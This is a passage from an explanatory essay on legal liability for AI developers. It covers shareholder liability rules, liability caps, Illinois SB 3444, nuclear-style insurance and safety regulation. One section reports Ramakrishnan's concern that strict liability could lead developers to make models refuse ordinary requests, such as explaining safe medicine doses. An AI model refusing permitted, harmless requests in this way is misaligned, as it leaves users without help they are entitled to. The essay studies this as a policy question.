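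Shareholders would still have more reason to watch the managers than they do now. Hansmann and Kraakman see this as an advantage because investors would pay attention to harm they can now ignore. Most shareholders would not need to inspect anything themselves, because analysts and liability insurers could sell risk assessments, and the share price would fall if a company became more dangerous. If managers did not respond, investors would at least put less money into companies of that kind. In the earlier model, the $100bn company would raise its spending on care from nothing to the ideal $6.9bn if shareholders could pay the other $900bn and managers took shareholders' losses fully into account.

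The pro rata rule could still make large shareholders too cautious. Someone who owned 10% of the developer would owe $90bn, and might well refuse a risky project that was good for everyone. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that large stakes in dangerous companies would become less attractive, and that this would weaken supervision by the investors best able to provide it. They call this a real social cost but expect it to be small. They also suggest that courts could reduce damages when a few people own most of the company.

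### Can small investors and pension savers bear it?

Hansmann and Kraakman thought unpaid damages were unlikely to exceed about five times a public company's value. At that level, someone with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, and an institution with 0.2% of its assets in the same shares would lose 1% of its assets. They compared the risk to driving, which exposes people to unlimited claims every day but deters few of them from doing it.

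A multiple of five may be too low for AI. In the $900bn example the multiple is nine, so the small investor would owe $45,000. In Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack and a company worth $800bn, the multiple is just over five. But if the same company caused $16 trillion of damage, the figure Friedman cites for the coronavirus pandemic, the multiple would be 19 and the investor would owe $95,000, the value of the rest of the portfolio. Diversification protects investors from this rule only up to a point, and the worst AI scenarios may exceed it.

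Pension funds are in a better position than most individuals. Hansmann and Kraakman think the simplest approach for a diversified fund is to make the fund pay, not its members. A fund with $50bn that had invested $100m in the developer would lose that $100m and owe another $900m, a total of 2% of its assets. That could mean higher contributions or smaller pensions for people who had no say in the investment. The burden is still modest compared with losing a house or a hospital, and without the pro rata rule the same $900m would fall on victims and taxpayers, who often include pension savers.

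Many savers would own the developer only through a listed technology company. Suppose that company is worth $3,000bn and holds 20% of the developer. It would owe $180bn, or 6% of its value. If it could raise the money, its own shareholders would owe nothing, and a pension fund with 5% of its assets in the company would lose another 0.3% of its total assets.

Employees are much more exposed. Hansmann and Kraakman would consider pursuing the members of employee share plans, because exempting them would give companies an easy way to avoid the rule. A researcher with $500,000 of shares would owe $4.5m in the $900bn example and would probably go bankrupt, even if she had no influence over the decision that caused the disaster. A developer would have to pay its staff more in cash or insure them against such claims. This objection still applies under pro rata liability, but it concerns one particular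 way of paying people, and an exemption for small holdings could resolve it.

### Who owes the money, and who collects it

A pro rata rule needs a date for deciding which shareholders are liable. If only those who held shares when a court gave judgment were liable, shareholders would sell before the trial. Making people liable for accidents that happened while they owned shares would prevent this, but some harm builds up over decades, and former shareholders could never be sure they were safe from claims. Hansmann and Kraakman would normally choose the day when victims filed their claims or the day when managers learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. If a computer worm escaped in March, managers realised in April that it would lead to lawsuits, and the first victims sued in June, the people who held shares on the day the managers realised this would owe the money. People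 who bought shares in July would not take on the debt.

Collection matters more because Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would also change who gets paid first. Lenders and suppliers would be paid from the company's assets before victims, who could claim the rest from shareholders. At present, victims of the earlier $100bn company with $50bn of debts would receive about $59bn. Under the proposal, they would receive $50bn from the company and a claim of $950bn against its shareholders. They would be better off if they collected more than about 1% of that claim after costs.

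Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 1992 that American states could not make pro rata shareholder liability work. Shareholders live all over the country, and a state's courts may have no power over someone whose only connection with the state is owning shares in a company there. Courts would also have to decide which state's law applied. Her objection seriously weakens any plan for a single state to introduce pro rata liability for shareholders in AI developers. It does not rule out a federal law, and Alexander herself showed how Congress might write one, according to Hansmann and Kraakman's *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992).

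Even then, someone would have to collect from a very large number of shareholders, many of whom would owe less than it would cost to sue them. Hansmann and Kraakman propose that one federal court hear all the claims. Shareholders could not reargue whether the company was at fault, and those who refused to pay would also owe the collection costs. Bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of people, and here the main dispute would be who owned shares on the chosen date. Victims might also recover most of the money without pursuing the smallest shareholders, since institutions already held about 45% of American shares in 1990.

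In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes avoiding the problem by making the people who control a company liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares. Victims could then usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. But a few founders and executives could pay much less of a $900bn bill than all the shareholders together, so the change may improve the company's decisions more than it helps the victims.

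### Shares that move out of reach

Hansmann and Kraakman recall in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* that their original article challenged critics to defend limited liability. Alexander accepted the challenge, as did her colleague Grundfest (1992), who argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* that financial markets would defeat the pro rata rule. His objection concerns who would own the shares once the rule was in force.

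In the earlier example, the 2% chance of catastrophe takes $18 off every $100 of shares. An investor whom American courts cannot reach can ignore that $18. He can therefore pay more for the shares than an American pension fund would, and both gain if the fund sells to him. Over time, the shares of dangerous companies would move to people who could not be made to pay, and everyone else would own safer companies. Investors could then use other financial contracts to get nearly the same mix of risks and returns as before. Share prices would hardly reflect the harm, and victims would recover little by suing.

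Grundfest describes several ways this could happen. A company could issue few ordinary shares and raise most of its money through convertible bonds, which are loans the holder can exchange for shares. Or a bank could set up a fund that owned shares in one dangerous company, and sell investors debt and options in the fund. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that courts could treat the people behind such schemes as shareholders. They add that even if convertible bonds replaced 90% of a large company's shares, the rule could work as long as the remaining owners were numerous and rich enough to pay.

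This dispute is particularly relevant to private AI developers because the venture funds that invest in them typically own little except shares in young companies. The fund in the earlier example, whose stake was worth $2bn, would owe $18bn and could pay only a small part of it. Unless the law made the fund's investors liable too, the fund would be the kind of owner Grundfest had in mind. Hansmann and Kraakman say the law should do this for investment funds generally. A venture fund's investors are often wealthy pension funds and endowments, so holding them liable would recover far more than suing the fund alone, but it would also remove one of the main reasons they invest in such funds.

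Foreign owners are harder to collect from, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge. Suppose investors beyond the reach of American courts own 40% of the developer. The victims would not receive those investors' $360bn share of the $900bn bill. One possible answer is to divide the whole bill among the other owners, so that a 1% holder would owe $15bn instead of $9bn. The company could compensate these owners with larger dividends, but sharing the bill this way would bring back part of the old problem, because each shareholder's bill would again depend on who owned the other shares.

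Hansmann and Kraakman also suggest that at least 60% of the shareholders in dangerous industries should be people or institutions that American courts can reach. They chose the figure arbitrarily and say 50% or 80% might be better. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance, and foreigners could still invest through a well-funded American institution. Grundfest objected that the plan might break treaties that promise foreign companies equal treatment. The 60% rule could also make raising money slower and more expensive for an AI developer that wanted tens of billions of dollars from foreign governments' investment funds.

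Pistor (2020), in *Limited liability is causing unlimited harm*, expects shareholders to move assets to safe havens and to ask their governments to threaten trade sanctions against countries that pass laws making them liable. She argues that these tactics would work less well as more countries passed such laws. The first country to do so would therefore have the most trouble.

Grundfest's objection is still serious, but its strength depends on who owns a developer's shares and how easily those shares could move. If most of the capital came from American institutions, pro rata liability could reach a large part of it. If the shares could easily move to foreign owners or thinly funded companies, the rule might add legal costs and do little for safety. Nobody knows how quickly they would move, or how much good investment the rule would prevent. Hansmann and Kraakman say only that pro rata liability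 is workable, and leave open whether its benefits would exceed its costs. Easterbrook and Fischel lacked the data to measure how much harm limited liability does.

### Double liability

One compromise would be to make shareholders liable for more than they invested, up to a limit. Under double liability, a shareholder can lose the shares and also owe up to the shares' value. American law once applied this rule to shareholders in national banks, and Hansmann and Kraakman point out that courts had little difficulty blocking attempts to avoid it.

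In the $100bn example, shareholders would owe at most another $100bn. A 1% holder would owe $1bn instead of $9bn, and the employee with $100,000 of shares would owe $100,000 instead of $900,000. If everyone paid, the victims would receive $200bn, or 20% of their losses, compared with 10% under limited liability.

Before buying shares, investors would know the most they could lose. Someone with 5% of a portfolio in the developer could lose 10% of the portfolio, made up of the original investment and an equal second payment, however large the disaster. Grundfest's objection would still apply, but shareholders would have less to gain from moving their shares out of reach. With a 2% chance of catastrophe, the second payment would cost them an average of $2 for every $100 of shares, compared with $18 under the pro rata rule. Collecting from small shareholders would be no easier, since each would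 owe less while a lawsuit would cost the same.

The law would have to define "value". The market price after the accident would not work, because the shares may be worthless by then. The bank rule used par value, the nominal amount printed on the share, but modern companies often set this at a fraction of a cent. The price paid is easy to prove, but it favours early investors. A venture fund that paid $200m for shares now worth $2bn would owe only $200m, and a founder who paid almost nothing would owe almost nothing. Both would owe much more if the law used the market value before the accident. For a private company, a court could use the price in the latest funding round, perhaps averaged with earlier rounds to reduce the effect of a single high or low price.

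Not every shareholder would have to make the second payment, either. During the financial crisis, Hill and Painter proposed making the highest-paid bankers personally liable for some of their bank's debts.

The effect on safety depends on the company's size relative to the harm it could do. The table uses the earlier model, in which a catastrophe costs $1,000bn and the company is strictly liable. The assumptions are that the second payment equals the company's assets, that every shareholder pays, and that managers care about this loss as much as the company's own.

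| Company's assets | Care under limited liability | Chance of catastrophe | Care under double liability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | none | 2% | none | 2% |
| $300bn | $0.9bn | 1.7% | $4.4bn | 0.8% |
| $500bn | $3.5bn | 1% | $6.9bn | 0.5% |
| $1,000bn | $6.9bn | 0.5% | $6.9bn | 0.5% |

Double liability has the largest effect on the companies in the middle. The owners of the company with $500bn can now lose $1,000bn, enough to pay for the whole catastrophe, so it takes as much care as society would want. The company with $100bn still spends nothing on care, because the $200bn its owners can now lose is below the model's $250bn threshold.

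## The case for limiting developers' liability further

Double liability would make a developer's owners pay more after a catastrophe. Some companies and writers instead favour a statute that limits what the company itself owes or excuses it from liability altogether, because they think tort law already exposes developers to too many claims. Their main economic argument is that a developer keeps only part of the value its product creates, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may give up work that would have left society better off.

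### Benefits a developer cannot charge for

In the earlier example, a release had a 5% chance of causing $2,000bn of harm, and owners who had to pay for all of it would decide against the release. That decision would be a mistake if the developer's $50bn from a success was less than about 47% of the success's value to everyone, because society would then gain from the release on average. The developer's share could plausibly be that low, since rivals can copy good ideas without paying for them.

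Innovators seem to keep far less. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the gain from new technology as extra profit between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gains at first and that their extra profits then wear away. If the developer in the example kept 2.2%, a successful release would be worth almost $2,300bn to society as a whole. The expected gain to society from going ahead would be about $2,060bn, but owners who faced full liability would still refuse.

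The 2.2% figure is a rough average and may not fit AI. According to a 2004 Econlib commentary, all corporate profits come to only 10% or 15% of the economy, and much of this is an ordinary return on buildings and equipment, which leaves little for innovation. The commentary expresses doubt that the figure should be treated as settled. AI developers might keep a larger share than the typical innovator if they have few competitors, or a smaller share if rivals give similar models away.

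The argument also supports a cap on liability for catastrophes less strongly than it first appears to. The owners of a company with $100bn would go ahead with this release without further protection. Uncaptured benefits matter more for smaller harms, which a company can pay for in full.

Ramakrishnan takes most of his examples from this smaller range. A model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Another model sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. A university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay in all these cases, even though it had done nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan expects developers to respond by holding back useful abilities. A developer might make its model refuse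 to explain safe doses of a common medicine, because a few users could harm themselves with the answer. It might also sell only to businesses, because some members of the public turn to chatbots during a mental health crisis. He thinks liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market in the same way.

Ramakrishnan draws a narrower conclusion from this than people who want immunity. He uses it to argue for a negligence standard over strict liability, because a court deciding whether a release was careless can weigh the benefits as well as the risks. Judges can also dismiss weak negligence claims early if such lawsuits would do the community more harm than good. Some people in the industry appear to believe that developers should never be liable when others misuse their models, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

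### Paying for the benefits directly

Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who proposed punitive damages for smaller cases, thinks governments should reward the benefits of AI with grants, tax credits or prizes and leave liability in place. Shavell made the same point about strict liability in general in 2018. A subsidy and a cap on liability can both make a worthwhile project profitable, but they have different effects on how much care developers take.

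Suppose again that waiting six months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, but that a rival would take $10bn of the developer's earnings in the meantime. The subsidy is $60bn, and the government pays it only if the release succeeds. The table gives the owners' expected gain from each choice.

| What the owners face | Release now | Wait six months | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap of $20bn | $46.5bn | $39.4bn | Release now |
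| No cap, but only $100bn to lose | $42.5bn | $38.6bn | Release now |
| Full payment for the harm | -$52.5bn | $19.6bn | Wait |
| Full payment and a subsidy | $4.5bn | $79.0bn | Wait |
| Only $100bn to lose and a subsidy | $99.5bn | $98.0bn | Release now |

Full liability only delays this release, because waiting lowers the risk enough to make the release profitable. The subsidy matters more for a project whose risk stays at 5%, since it turns an expected loss of $52.5bn into a gain of $4.5bn. But a subsidy does not give a judgment-proof company the assets it lacks to pay damages. Even with the subsidy, owners with only $100bn to lose release the model at once, although the advantage over waiting is smaller than before.

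Ramakrishnan has a good objection to the subsidy proposal for everyday uses. If a user asks for code that could be harmless or could be part of an attack, a developer that is strictly liable for any attack has a reason to refuse. A large general subsidy does not change that, because the company receives the money whether or not it answers. The government would have to pay for particular abilities in particular situations, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will pass such a scheme or that officials would know enough to run it. This objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, because officials would have far fewer decisions to judge. They could more easily assess one release of a model that might help to design a virus than millions of answers about medicines and code.

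### Technologies that grew up with little liability

Supporters of more protection also appeal to history. Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists technologies whose makers faced limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Ball considers software the most important case. Developers sell it "as is", under contracts that disclaim responsibility. Tort law deals mainly with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to say what a careful programmer would do. Ball calls software the main driver of American innovation and growth for at least two decades, and he fears that tort liability could halt both.

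The list is suggestive, but Ball does not compare these technologies with similar ones that had no protection. Cars, for example, became a huge industry even though their makers faced constant lawsuits. Some of the protections came with conditions. American rocket companies need a federal licence and must show that they can cover claims by the public up to a set amount. Regulators had to authorise the COVID vaccines, and a federal programme can compensate people the vaccines seriously injured.

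Ball does not expect software's protection to last, and he is unsure whether it should last for AI. He thinks developers who simply defend the present position are taking the greatest risk, because judges could extend liability to AI without new legislation. One compromise he considers would put developers under a central regulator, similar to the one that approves medicines, in return for complete protection or firm limits on what they owe. Under another, a developer that followed recognised industry standards would be safe from lawsuits, while one that ignored them could still sell its products and rely on insurance. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would similarly have let developers use certification by a state-approved private body as a defence in injury lawsuits.

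Ball's most unusual idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use. The terms would be generous for a florist and stricter for a hospital, and the developer would be immune from tort claims in return. A reader objected that this leaves out the central question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball would allow the contracts to include payments to bystanders, but the bystanders would have no part in negotiating them. He also accepts that such contracts probably could not deal with catastrophes by themselves. For those he suggests technical standards or, in the longer term, collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

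### One rule for the whole country

A developer usually releases the same model in every American state, so the strictest state's law can determine what people everywhere receive. The fifty states' legislatures and courts could also set fifty different standards of care. And a state has reason to count damage to its own residents more heavily than benefits to people elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California's governor to have the state treat developers that follow federal or international safety frameworks as complying with its own rules (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

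These are good reasons for a uniform rule, but they don't show that the rule should be lenient. Congress could impose either strict liability for AI catastrophes or a cap on liability nationwide. In 2026, OpenAI supported a state bill that addressed both questions at once, combining a step towards national standards with almost complete protection from the largest claims.

### Illinois SB 3444

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. The bill would have given frontier developers that met certain conditions immunity from liability for "critical harms". Immunity goes further than a cap, because a protected developer would have owed the victims nothing.

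A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of damage to property, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. If a criminal directed a cyberattack step by step with a model's help, the developer would probably have remained liable under ordinary law.

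The threshold would have had the strange effect of protecting developers only when the harm was large enough. If a model had helped a terrorist seriously injure 99 people, and property damage stayed below $1bn, its developer could have been liable to all of them. If the same attack had seriously injured 100 people, a protected developer would have owed them nothing.

The bill covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100m of computing. It set no minimum for a developer's revenue or assets and did not require insurance, so a company that could pay almost nothing would have received the same protection as a rich one.

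To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for serious risks, what results would lead it to act, how it reduced the risks, how it protected its unreleased models from theft, and how it would monitor for harm after release. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these measures. For example, a developer had to state whether and how it would use outside experts, but could apparently comply by stating that it would use none. It could also redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets.

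The publication requirements would not have applied if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference, in abilities or risks, from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified without meeting them by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Complying with another state's similar safety framework would have counted too. The act would have lapsed once federal law set overlapping requirements, ending the protection from lawsuits unless Congress passed its own.

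A negligence rule gives richer companies an incentive to take care. SB 3444 would have removed that incentive for the harms it covered, because those companies would have paid no damages for carelessness short of recklessness. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that found strong evidence of danger and released its model anyway might therefore have lost protection that it could have kept by looking less closely.

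### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

OpenAI changed its approach with Illinois's SB 3444, moving from mostly resisting restrictive bills to actively backing a permissive one, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with American state and local governments, said that a good transparency law should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

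Munis also interviewed two law professors. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the defendant's state of mind does not usually matter legally when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intentional harm involving AI would be very hard to prove. Weil objected that developers would receive near-total protection from liability for extreme events just for meeting a very weak requirement.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support SB 3444's protection from liability. Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote for the company that it had backed the bill as a step towards national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the liability clause as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces her statement and a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI's silence on the clause is hard to reconcile with its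 earlier support for SB 3444, because protection from liability was the bill's central provision. The company's later position left SB 3444 without its most prominent supporter.

The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline several times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Even if it had passed, an Illinois statute would have protected developers only in part. People injured in Ohio, for example, could still have sued in an Ohio court under Ohio law.

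### The nuclear industry's capped liability

Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when private companies were unwilling to build reactors without knowing the most an accident could cost them. The Act gives the public more in return than SB 3444 would have. The operator of a large reactor must carry private liability insurance, which has stood at $500m per site since 2024. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator of a large American reactor must contribute up to about $166m for each reactor it runs, whether or not its own plants were involved. The insurance and the contributions from about 95 reactors come to roughly $16bn. If the damage exceeds that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress has undertaken to review the accident and decide what further compensation to provide. After a serious release of radiation, operators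 must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not need to prove carelessness.

The fund would cover only 1.6% of a $1,000bn disaster. But victims of smaller accidents may do better with the fund than by suing one operator with few assets.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes capping frontier AI developers' liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable up to the cap however careful it had been, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. The developer would also have to carry insurance.

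A cap on liability normally reduces what victims receive, but Trout wants one well above what developers could pay by themselves. Suppose a company has $10bn and the law sets a cap of $200bn, with compulsory insurance up to that amount. After a $1,000bn catastrophe, the victims would receive $200bn instead of $10bn. Trout argues that insurers need the cap because they can't offer unlimited cover at an affordable price. Making one company liable also reduces the number of lawsuits and lets insurers commit more money to each policy. He adds that frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it, which is another reason to keep premiums affordable.

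Compulsory insurance would also correct for developers' optimism. The developers that invest most heavily may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a problem economists call the winner's curse. With insurance, they would have to pay a premium every year instead of facing a distant loss they could dismiss.

Trout's $200bn cap now looks too low for the largest developers. He suggests that raising it much higher would lead companies to do less without making them more careful. But Ball put Anthropic's value at $800bn in his cyberattack example, and a $200bn cap could reduce what victims receive from a company of that size. Much of an AI company's value might disappear after a catastrophe, so victims may lose less from the cap than this comparison suggests. A legislature would still have to revise the cap as developers grew.

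The cap would also weaken the effect of premiums on safety. In the earlier model, if a company were insured up to $200bn, the first dollar it spent on care would save it only 80 cents in premiums, so it would spend nothing on care voluntarily. Its $4bn premium might discourage some projects but would not make the others safer. The scheme therefore depends on insurers requiring precautions directly.

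Trout expects that insurers would need to study the technology and inspect AI companies, because they would have too few past accidents to set prices from. Nuclear insurers already send specialised engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear operators also belong to a separate body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's two most senior executives had ignored warnings, which led to their dismissal. Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation, and he thinks governments would have to help with losses too large for private insurers.

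AI developers could not easily copy the fund that reactor operators share. There are many reactors but only a few frontier developers, and five companies would each have to promise $40bn to raise $200bn. The same flaw might also appear in several companies' models at once.

The four schemes differ most in what the public receives in exchange for the protection.

| Scheme | What the company owes | Money set aside for victims | What else the public receives |
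|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Its insured amount plus a fixed contribution per reactor | About $16bn | Federal licensing and inspection |
| Trout's proposal | All covered harm up to a high cap | Compulsory insurance up to the cap | Insurers' inspections and research |
| Central regulator, as in Hyperdimensional | Nothing, or a limited sum | None specified | Binding technical standards |
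| SB 3444 | Nothing, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | None | A published protocol and report |

### Where the law stands

Illinois chose transparency rules without immunity in SB 315, which became law in the summer of 2026. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), its main provisions require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500m, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It takes effect in January 2027, and yearly audits by outside experts will be required from 2028.

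California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties but do not require the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only state attorneys general can enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws, so a victim cannot sue a developer simply for breaking one of them. California's penalty is at most $1m per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. But that penalty is for breaking the transparency rules and is separate from any damages the company might owe. None of the three laws caps those damages.

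Other bills would make it easier to sue. The *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which another Illinois senator introduced a day after SB 3444, sets out when people could bring product liability claims against AI developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also hold a business that substantially changed an AI product liable as if it had developed the product. In Congress, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal right to bring product liability claims over AI in September 2025. By contrast, the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 to protect developers from lawsuits over errors their models make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them, provided the developers published information about those models.

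Efforts to override state AI laws have had mixed results. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge some of them in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state's tort law.

The European Union has moved towards more liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Hyperdimensional wrongly describes Europe's new software liability as excluding AI systems. The European Commission abandoned a proposal on AI liability in 2025, but that was a separate measure on fault-based claims.

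Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Where technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The previous directive, from 1985, allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect at €70m or more. The new directive removes that option and prevents companies from excluding their liability by contract. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot recover purely financial losses or damage to property they use only for work under the directive. It also does not require developers to carry insurance, so a developer could owe its victims far more than it could pay.

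## The case for safety rules instead of damages

No change in liability can make a developer and its owners pay for harm that exceeds everything they have. Some writers therefore want governments to rely mainly on safety rules, which set out what a developer must do before it releases a model. In the earlier example, a company with $100bn spent nothing on care under either strict liability or negligence. If a rule required it to spend $6.9bn on effective precautions before release, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 2% to 0.5%, even though the company still could not pay for the harm.

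### Choosing between rules and lawsuits

The standard comparison of the two approaches is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983). He argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) applies these considerations to chatbots. Its main example is a lawyer who relies on a wrong answer from ChatGPT and damages his client's case.

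Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the danger better than officials do. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of Shavell cutting down a tree in his own backyard. No agency would know as much as he does about the chance that it would hit his neighbour's garage. Officials have the advantage when a danger is obvious, such as speeding past a school, or when judging it takes specialised medical or ecological knowledge. Sarel thinks AI developers know more than regulators about their own systems and about what precautions would cost. That favours liability, though less clearly for catastrophes. For example, a public health agency may know more than a developer about whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus.

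The case for safety rules over damages is stronger when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell gives hotel fires, collapsing dams and nuclear accidents as examples of disasters that can cost more than the people responsible for them own. A large developer could easily compensate the lawyer's client for a modest loss, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer.

Rules also have the advantage when injurers can escape lawsuits. People may not sue if the harm is thinly spread, appears years later, or is hard to trace, and all of these problems can arise with AI. Misinformation may hurt many people slightly, and Sarel points out that a system may have learned the right answer by the time someone sues over the wrong one. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. In the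 earlier model, even a company that could pay the full $1,000bn would spend nothing on care if it had only a one-in-five chance of having to pay.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has been hurt, while an agency has to check every company, careful or not. Shavell (2012) makes this argument about negligence in particular in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Sarel expects AI regulation to be especially costly, since developers can move their servers abroad and each government may leave regulation to other governments. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an agency would have few to inspect. In the example, moving the company with $100bn from no care to the ideal amount saves society about $8bn, which would pay for a great deal of inspection.

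Sarel concludes that three of the four considerations tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, but one of the three, ability to pay, does so only if the developer has enough money. For a catastrophe, knowledge and administrative cost still tend to favour liability, while ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour rules. One consideration can outweigh the others, so counting them does not show which approach is better. Shavell proves that rules do better than liability whenever injurers' assets are low enough, even if the regulator cannot tell dangerous companies from safer ones.

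The earlier model roughly shows how badly a regulator could misjudge the right level of care and still do better than the courts. The table compares strict liability alone with a safety rule alone, using the same measure of cost to society as before.

| Company's assets | Cost to society under strict liability | Required spending that would cost society less |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $20bn | Any amount up to $19.6bn |
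| $300bn | $17.6bn | $0.9bn to $16.9bn |
| $500bn | $13.5bn | $3.5bn to $11.4bn |
| $1,000bn | $11.9bn | None |

The regulator could require the company with $100bn to spend almost three times the ideal amount, and society would still be better off. Strict liability already leads the company with $1,000bn to take the right amount of care, so even a perfect rule would add nothing there. These figures leave out the cost of running the agency and assume that the company spends the money on precautions that work.

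### A supporting role for tort law

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They describe tort law's role as "important, albeit subsidiary", and see it as a stopgap until governments regulate frontier AI and a useful addition afterwards.

Some arguments for safety rules would apply even to a developer that could pay for any disaster. A tort claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so courts may not explain what reasonable care requires until the technology has changed. Some harms, such as election interference, are not the injuries or property damage that tort law usually covers. Judges and juries may struggle with technical evidence, and the experts who could help them often have close ties to the developers.

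Negligence law can discourage a company from looking for dangers, because its own test results might later help a victim prove that it was careless. A legislature can address this by requiring developers to run tests and keep records of them. This is a strong argument for rules about testing, since courts, insurers and regulators need to know what a model can do.

### What happened with cyber insurance

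The case for liability often depends on insurers, who could charge careless developers more and require precautions. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Institute for Law & AI website, 2025), Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that this would work for many of the most significant AI risks. They base this on the record of cyber insurance over more than two decades.

Insurers had little information about how often cyberattacks happened or what they cost, because companies did not have to report most of them. Early policies mainly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to report. Insurers built up their own records, but attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

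Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details of how a company had set up protections such as encryption. More thorough inspections might have driven customers to competitors. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also didn't know which protections worked best. The lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which protections had been in place when an attack succeeded, in case the information came out in a lawsuit.

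Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model wrote the malicious code, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. A flaw in one widely used model could also hurt many insured companies at once. Insurers might then help developers avoid lawsuits without making the models safer, for instance by demanding symbolic safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough to study.

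This is good evidence against assuming that insurers will supervise AI developers well, but it is less conclusive about liability itself. A developer that must pay part of a loss itself has a reason to be careful even if its insurer does not monitor it. Cyber insurers also had many customers, while an insurer of frontier developers would have only a few and could inspect each one closely, as nuclear insurers do. Schwarcz and Wolff mainly recommend that companies report risks and incidents, which is a much weaker measure than requiring approval before release.

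### Fines run into the same limit

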